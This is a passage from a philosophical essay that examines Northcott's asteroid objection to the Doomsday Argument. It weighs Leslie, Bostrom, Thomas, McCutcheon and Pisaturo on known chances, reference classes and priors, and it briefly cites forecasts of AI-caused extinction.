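The asteroid is a harder case for Leslie than the quantum event, although Northcott presents the quantum event as the more serious problem. A few days before the asteroid arrives, its path is practically settled, and the probability of 0.5 reflects imprecise measurements. If the shift is blocked only by indeterminism, Leslie's method still applies to the asteroid and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.994.

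Other writers doubt that indeterminism makes a difference. Bostrom thinks the self-sampling assumption applies with or without it. Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, calls Leslie's appeal to indeterminism "sloppy thinking", but agrees that dice with known odds are a counterexample and that our situation may be different because we lack such knowledge. McCutcheon also thinks that what matters is whether we know the chance. On this view, birth rank would not override the quantum figure, or the astronomers' figure if we can treat it as a known chance. The view needs a justification, though, since Bostrom's Joe knows the chance too.

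### The case for keeping the known chance

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, uses an example close to Northcott's. There is a 1/2 chance that humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people, and a 1/2 chance that it lasts until there have been 100 quadrillion. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person. The usual doomsday calculation makes early extinction a million times more likely than late extinction, but Thomas argues that your credence in early extinction should be 1/2.

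He starts from the fact that people who bet on coins normally know who they are and roughly what time it is. If the Principal Principle applied only to people without such knowledge, it would hardly ever apply. Thomas therefore proposes that it applies to anyone whose evidence picks out exactly one person at one time in each possible world that the evidence allows:

credence(outcome, given E and "I am G") = chance(outcome, given E).

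Here E describes the world without specifying who you are, and "I am G" identifies you within it. There is exactly one 70 billionth person whether humanity dies out early or late. So if you know your birth rank, you should follow the chances, as you ordinarily would.

The difficulty is with what you must believe before you learn your rank. To end at 1/2 after a million-to-one shift towards early extinction, you must have started with odds of a million to one in favour of late extinction. Thomas admits that this sounds ridiculously confident, but replies that a person with almost no idea who or when they are is in a ridiculous position anyway. The self-indication assumption would give the same odds, but Thomas doesn't have to treat your existence as evidence for a larger population. Because the principle covers only outcomes with known chances, it does not by itself require physicists to prefer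 the more populous of two theories of the cosmos.

Thomas writes in a footnote that if you know early and late extinction differ only in some future event, you have already ruled out any birth rank that early extinction would make impossible. Learning your exact rank should then have little or no effect. This fits Northcott's story particularly well, because everyone in it knows that the asteroid has not yet arrived. A defender of the Doomsday Argument could reply that old evidence still counts if we have never taken proper account of it, but Thomas's principle is an account of what that evidence supports, and it gives a probability of 1/2.

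Bostrom and Thomas both have consistent positions, but Thomas has the better argument on this point. Birth rank is inadmissible in Bostrom's sense only if it makes a smaller population more probable, which is the step in dispute. Bostrom's reply explains how someone who already accepts the self-sampling assumption can avoid contradicting physics, but it offers little to anyone who does not. Thomas makes a similar complaint about Lewis's treatment of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss. Lewis held that she has inadmissible evidence about the toss once she learns that it is Monday, and Thomas finds this hard to justify independently.

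Thomas allows for chances in a deterministic world, such as the 1/2 chance of heads given a rough description of how someone tosses a coin. It is less clear whether a probability that comes from errors in measuring an asteroid's path is a chance in this sense. The principle applies straightforwardly to the quantum event, but it applies to the asteroid only if we treat its path like the coin's.

### One civilization or many

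McCutcheon gives an example that supports the known chance without any theory of admissibility. In an infinite cosmos, someone tosses a fair coin for each civilization when its population reaches 200 billion births. If the coin lands heads, the civilization is destroyed at once. If it lands tails, the civilization continues until 200 trillion people have lived. Someone who knows this, but not their own birth rank, should think they are a thousand times more likely to belong to a long-lived civilization than a short-lived one, because the long-lived ones contain a thousand times as many people. If they then learn that they are among the first 200 billion, they should return to even odds, since half of the people with such early ranks live in civilizations whose coin lands heads.

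The same reasoning applies to asteroids. If a thousand planets like ours each faced an asteroid with a 0.5 chance of hitting, about five hundred would survive. People who gave their own planet a 0.994 probability of destruction would be badly miscalibrated.

According to Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, Leslie answered cases like this by accepting the frequencies when there are many tosses and many actual groups of people, but not when there is a single toss and one species. In the single case, he argued, the larger group may never exist, and people who never exist cannot find themselves anywhere. Bostrom replied that the number of observers who exist however the toss comes out is what matters, not the number of tosses.

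That reply greatly changes the asteroid calculation. If our reference class includes a quadrillion observers elsewhere in the universe, the self-sampling assumption compares a total of a quadrillion plus 60 billion with a quadrillion plus 10 trillion. These are almost the same, so the probability of impact rises only from 0.5 to about 0.502. The result therefore seriously conflicts with the astronomers' estimate only if the universe is nearly empty or the reference class excludes aliens. In the 2001 paper, Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that we are alone, but says this is almost certainly false if space is infinite.

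McCutcheon does not conclude that birth rank is useless. On his reading of Carter, it is evidence about general theories, such as how often civilizations die young, and affects our view of a particular event only through them. Let x be the fraction of civilizations that end at 200 billion people instead of 200 trillion. Discovering that you have an early rank multiplies your credence in each value of x by a factor proportional to

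1 ÷ (1,000 − 999x),

which is larger when early extinction is more common. If you already know that x is 0.5, there are no other values for your credence to move to, and your probability of early extinction stays at 0.5. If you think every value of x equally likely, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. If your credence is concentrated near 0 and 1, it can reach 0.97.

On this reading the asteroid seems to belong with the coin tosses, since whether a rock hits one planet is no evidence about what happens on others. Schwarz's digit seems to belong with the theories, because a physical constant is presumably the same for every civilization that might build his device. Birth rank would then still make us almost certain that the digit is even. McCutcheon's distinction removes the conflict with known chances, but it doesn't make Schwarz's case any less strange.

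*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* (2003) applied a similar distinction to asteroids thirteen years before Northcott. It recommends letting doomsday reasoning raise the probability of a danger only if that danger affects civilizations throughout the universe. By this rule, we should worry more that astronomers have missed many asteroids, but not about the orbit of any particular asteroid.

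## Whether the dilemma reaches humanity's actual future

A defender could concede the asteroid case and still apply the Doomsday Argument to humanity's longer future, for which nobody has an estimate as well founded as the astronomers' 0.5. Northcott tries to rule this out by making the asteroid case less certain and then extending the result to humanity's real prospects.

### A less certain asteroid

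In the revised case, scientists are unsure how probable a collision is. Their probability distribution over the possible values is now wide instead of narrow, but its mean is still 0.5. Northcott thinks doomsday reasoning still should not move our estimate away from 0.5. The evidence still supports 0.5 as the best estimate, and he sees no reason why a wider spread would make it more rational to depart from it. He compares this to estimating a coin's bias from 10 tosses instead of 100. We are less certain after 10 tosses, but it would be just as irrational to replace the estimate they support with another number.

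He thinks the Mars and quantum examples still work even if our observations of the two asteroids are rough and the probability of 0.5 in the quantum case is only a best guess from standard scientific methods.

The coin comparison supports only part of this. Suppose you begin by treating every possible bias as equally plausible, and then see half the tosses land heads. You should give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, whether you saw 10 tosses or 100. If five more tosses all land heads, that probability should rise to 0.65 if you had seen 10 tosses before, but only to 0.52 if you had seen 100. You have no more right to ignore an uncertain estimate than a certain one, but new evidence about the bias should change the uncertain one more. A defender of the Doomsday Argument thinks birth rank is evidence that the scientists left out, and the coin comparison doesn't settle whether that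 is true.

Northcott is right about anyone who applies Leslie's factor directly to the odds of a collision. That calculation uses only the mean probability, so it gives the same answer for both asteroids. If the adjustment is unreasonable when the probability is precise, uncertainty about the probability is not enough to make it reasonable.

### From the asteroid to real forecasts

Northcott next orders the cases by increasing uncertainty: the original asteroid, the less certain asteroid, and real forecasts of extinction. The added uncertainty in the second case did not make a doomsday adjustment acceptable, so he asks why still more uncertainty should. Anyone who thinks it does must say how much uncertainty makes the adjustment acceptable, and why. Otherwise, he concludes, departing from our best forecast of humanity's future also means implicitly believing in miracles.

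But an adjustment can grow gradually, without any point at which it suddenly becomes acceptable. In McCutcheon's example of many civilizations, if we know that the fraction that end early is 0.5, an early birth rank doesn't change our probability of early extinction. If we think the fraction is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, an early birth rank raises that probability to 0.52. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the probability rises to 0.82. The mean is 0.5 in each case, but the adjustment grows because we are less certain of the fraction and birth rank gives us more information about it.

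Whether birth rank should change a forecast also depends on what the forecast is uncertain about. Astronomers who have measured an asteroid's path badly are uncertain about that asteroid, not about how often civilizations die young. On McCutcheon's reading, birth rank should not change their estimate, however uncertain it is. A forecast of extinction through war or some future technology is different, because it depends partly on whether species like ours usually survive such dangers. The less certain asteroid is therefore not really an intermediate case between the original asteroid and a real forecast.

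Real forecasts also lack a known chance. Thomas ties credence to known chances, which settles the quantum case but not questions whose chances nobody knows. Leslie makes much the same distinction, giving up the doomsday shift for dice we know to be fair but keeping it for humanity's future. Northcott says that adjusting a real forecast goes against scientists' recommendations as much as it does in the asteroid case, but scientists have no agreed figure for humanity's survival. His continuity argument works against a defender who appeals only to uncertainty, but not against one who distinguishes known chances from open questions about how species like ours usually fare.

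### Future births and total births

Ronald Pisaturo gives a reason for leaving real forecasts unchanged that does not depend on a comparison with an asteroid. In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2009) and a 2011 summary, *The Doomsday Argument and Self-Sampling Assumption are wrong*, he argues that Leslie puts the wrong probabilities into the formula. The formula requires a probability for each total number of births, judged before you know your birth rank, but evidence about nuclear war or disease gives probabilities for the number of births from now on.

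Leslie starts with a risk of doom in the next 150 years, or roughly 20 billion births. Since about 60 billion people have already been born, he treats this risk as the prior probability that the total number of people ever born will be 80 billion. Pisaturo objects that someone who did not yet know their birth rank could not add the 60 billion past births.

If the probability concerns future births and does not depend on how many people came before, learning your birth rank should not change it. A 1 percent risk over the next 20 billion births is 1 percent whether 60 billion or 600 billion people have already lived. Greenberg makes a similar point in *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of Leslie's book in the London Review of Books. Both of Leslie's hypotheses start from the present, so the person doing the calculation is certain to be alive at the start of either. This would let Northcott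 extend his dilemma to humanity's actual future, as he wants, because the astronomers' 0.5 and a forecaster's 1 percent would both already apply to people in our position.

Pisaturo also argues that the self-sampling assumption conflicts with Leslie's belief that the risk will fall once humanity spreads through the galaxy. Suppose the only danger to a species is an asteroid strike, with a yearly probability of q until now and a much smaller r from now on, because the species has just built a defence. If the whole gap between strikes lasts N years, then

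P(we are in year Y of the gap) ∝ ((1 − q) ÷ (1 − r))^Y,

which falls as Y increases. With q at 1 percent and r at 0.01 percent, being 100 years into the gap is only about 0.37 times as probable as being at its start. The self-sampling assumption, applied to years, would make every year equally probable. On Pisaturo's model we should expect to be early in a long gap, so finding ourselves early is no evidence against a long future.

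A reader of the summary objected that in this model the date of the defence moves whenever the present moves, and wanted that date held fixed while only the present varied. Pisaturo replied that Leslie's own information is relative to the present, since Leslie expects humanity to be able to colonize the galaxy 150 years from now, however many births have already occurred.

The reader's objection points to a repair for Leslie's calculation. Suppose we know that a dangerous period begins around the 60 billionth birth, and that humanity has a 1 percent chance of dying out during the following 20 billion births. Someone who knew this but had forgotten their own place in history could assign a prior of 1 percent to a total of about 80 billion births, and then update on their birth rank as Leslie recommends. A defender of Leslie can therefore fill the gap Pisaturo found in his presentation, but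 the calculation still depends on whether that person should regard every birth rank as equally probable.

### Setting the prior before any evidence

Northcott allows that the Doomsday Argument can escape the dilemma in one way, by setting our probability for each date of doom before we consider any empirical evidence, which then revises that probability. This reverses Leslie's order, in which the evidence comes first. Northcott accepts that the final probability would be the same in either order, but he thinks the difference matters philosophically. The trumping objection applies to using abstract reasoning to adjust a well-founded estimate, but not to using it to choose a prior, because a Bayesian has to start somewhere and the evidence can still displace the prior.

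The escape works only if the empirical probability is uncertain and the evidence has not removed nearly all of the prior's influence. The original asteroid case fails the first condition, so the astronomers' 0.5 still replaces whatever probability the Doomsday Argument supplied. When the collision probability is less certain, the prior can retain some influence. Northcott then allows different collision probabilities for Earth and Mars, because the prior makes it more likely that the two situations differ physically in some way that the rough observations missed.

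An ordinary Bayesian can't accept that the order matters in this way. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and the product is the same in any order. *The Doomsday Argument* also relies on this principle. Two people with the same evidence might both give the less certain asteroid a 0.3 chance of hitting, one by adjusting the scientists' 0.5 and the other by starting with a doomsday prior. They will make the same bets and plans, so it is hard to see how only one of them could believe in miracles. The trumping objection fails for the less certain asteroid if 0.3 is reasonable, and the escape fails if it is not.

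Jeffrey's rule, a method of updating on uncertain evidence, would give Northcott a reason to care about the order of updates. The rule lets an observation set a new probability for an outcome without making it certain. The astronomers' report would set the probability of a collision to 0.5 whatever it had been before, which is close to what Northcott means by trumping. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) points out that changing the order of updates under Jeffrey's rule can change the result. If a miss would lead to a total of 10 trillion people, the probability of a collision is 0.5 when we take birth rank into account before the report and 0.994 when we do so afterwards. Northcott would therefore have to withdraw his claim that the order makes no numerical difference. He would also need to show that the astronomers' figure should stand even after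 we take birth rank into account, which is the point in dispute.

Northcott does not say what the purely a priori prior would be, and Leslie's factor can't supply one. Schwarz considers a prior that gives every total from 1 to 10^100 the same probability. Updating this prior on a birth rank of 60 billion gives a probability of about 0.25 percent that the total is at most 100 billion, and about 96 percent that it exceeds 100 trillion. Gott's prior, proportional to 1/N, gives 40 percent and 0.06 percent for the same two possibilities. Both calculations use the same birth rank and self-sampling assumption, but only Gott's prior makes an early end look likely.

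Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, avoids choosing a single prior. He represents ignorance with a whole set of priors and accepts only predictions on which all of them agree. His target is Gott's version of the argument, and his set contains priors proportional to 1/N^γ for every γ greater than 1. He argues that the upper limit on N at 95 percent confidence grows without bound as γ approaches 1, so no prediction follows. His formulas do not support this. If n is our birth rank, they give

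P(N ≤ x) = 1 − (n/x)^γ,

which puts the 95 percent limit at n × 20^(1/γ). As γ approaches 1, the limit approaches 20n, or 1.2 trillion people, which is Gott's own figure. Every prior in the set therefore agrees that the total is probably below 1.2 trillion. Benétreau-Dupin could still reach his conclusion by adding nearly flat priors like Schwarz's with higher and higher maximum totals, since the limit rises with the maximum. A defender who took Northcott's escape with so broad a set of priors would have no forecast left to defend.

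Imprecise priors do less damage to Leslie's version. If the evidence supports any probability of early doom between 0.1 and 10 percent, multiplying the odds by 100 turns that range into roughly 9 to 92 percent. The result is vague, but every prior in the set has shifted towards early doom. Only someone who began by allowing any probability between 0 and 1 would end up with the same range.

A prior set before all evidence would also be set before the evidence that we exist. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, distinguish the probability that we belong to a species with a very large total population from the more basic probability that a history contains such a population. Starting with the more basic probability raises the question of whether our existence is evidence for larger populations. If it is, as the self-indication assumption holds, the doomsday shift disappears.

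### Has the evidence swamped the prior?

Northcott suspects that our existing evidence about humanity's future far outweighs a doomsday prior. We know a good deal about human evolution, the astronomical fate of Earth, the frequency of supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts, and the prospects for war and space colonization. An estimate based on so many observations might have a very low variance, leaving the prior with almost no weight. Northcott admits that this is hard to prove or disprove, because nobody can carry out the full calculation.

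The amount of evidence matters less here than what it is about. Ten thousand tosses of a coin would outweigh almost any initial opinion about its bias, but they would not outweigh a glimpse of how the next toss landed. If birth rank is evidence about humanity's own fate, as the glimpse is about that one toss, then a precise estimate of the risk does not weaken it. If birth rank is evidence only about how often civilizations end early, then enough knowledge of other civilizations could make it redundant. But we have not observed any other civilizations, and most of the evidence Northcott lists comes from the history of one planet.

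Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, lists the replacement of humans by computers among the threats that the Doomsday Argument magnifies. Extinction caused by AI easily meets Northcott's uncertainty condition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus, as of March 2026, of 5 percent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about 3 percentage points of which come from AI. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, puts the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50 percent with no stated deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that such estimates rely heavily on theory and personal judgement about events that have never happened, so swamping looks unlikely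 here as well. It is less clear that birth rank should raise these figures, because the total number of observers might be enormous if the machines that replaced us belonged to our reference class.

Northcott's remaining objection concerns a calculation in *The End of the World*, where Leslie raises the probability of early doom from 0.01 to 0.5, or even to 0.99. Northcott calls such calculations irrelevant because he thinks they assume that the empirical and doomsday estimates are equally uncertain. But Leslie multiplies the odds of early doom rather than averaging the two estimates. An average that gave them equal weight could never exceed 0.505. Leslie must multiply the odds by about 100 to reach 0.5 and by about 10,000 to reach 0.99, however uncertain the 0.01 is.

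Leslie's own forecast was less extreme. In *The end is nigh*, he says that the Doomsday Argument led him to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from 5 percent to 40 percent, which multiplies the odds by about 13. He based the 5 percent, which he calls a "guesstimate", on a survey of the known dangers.
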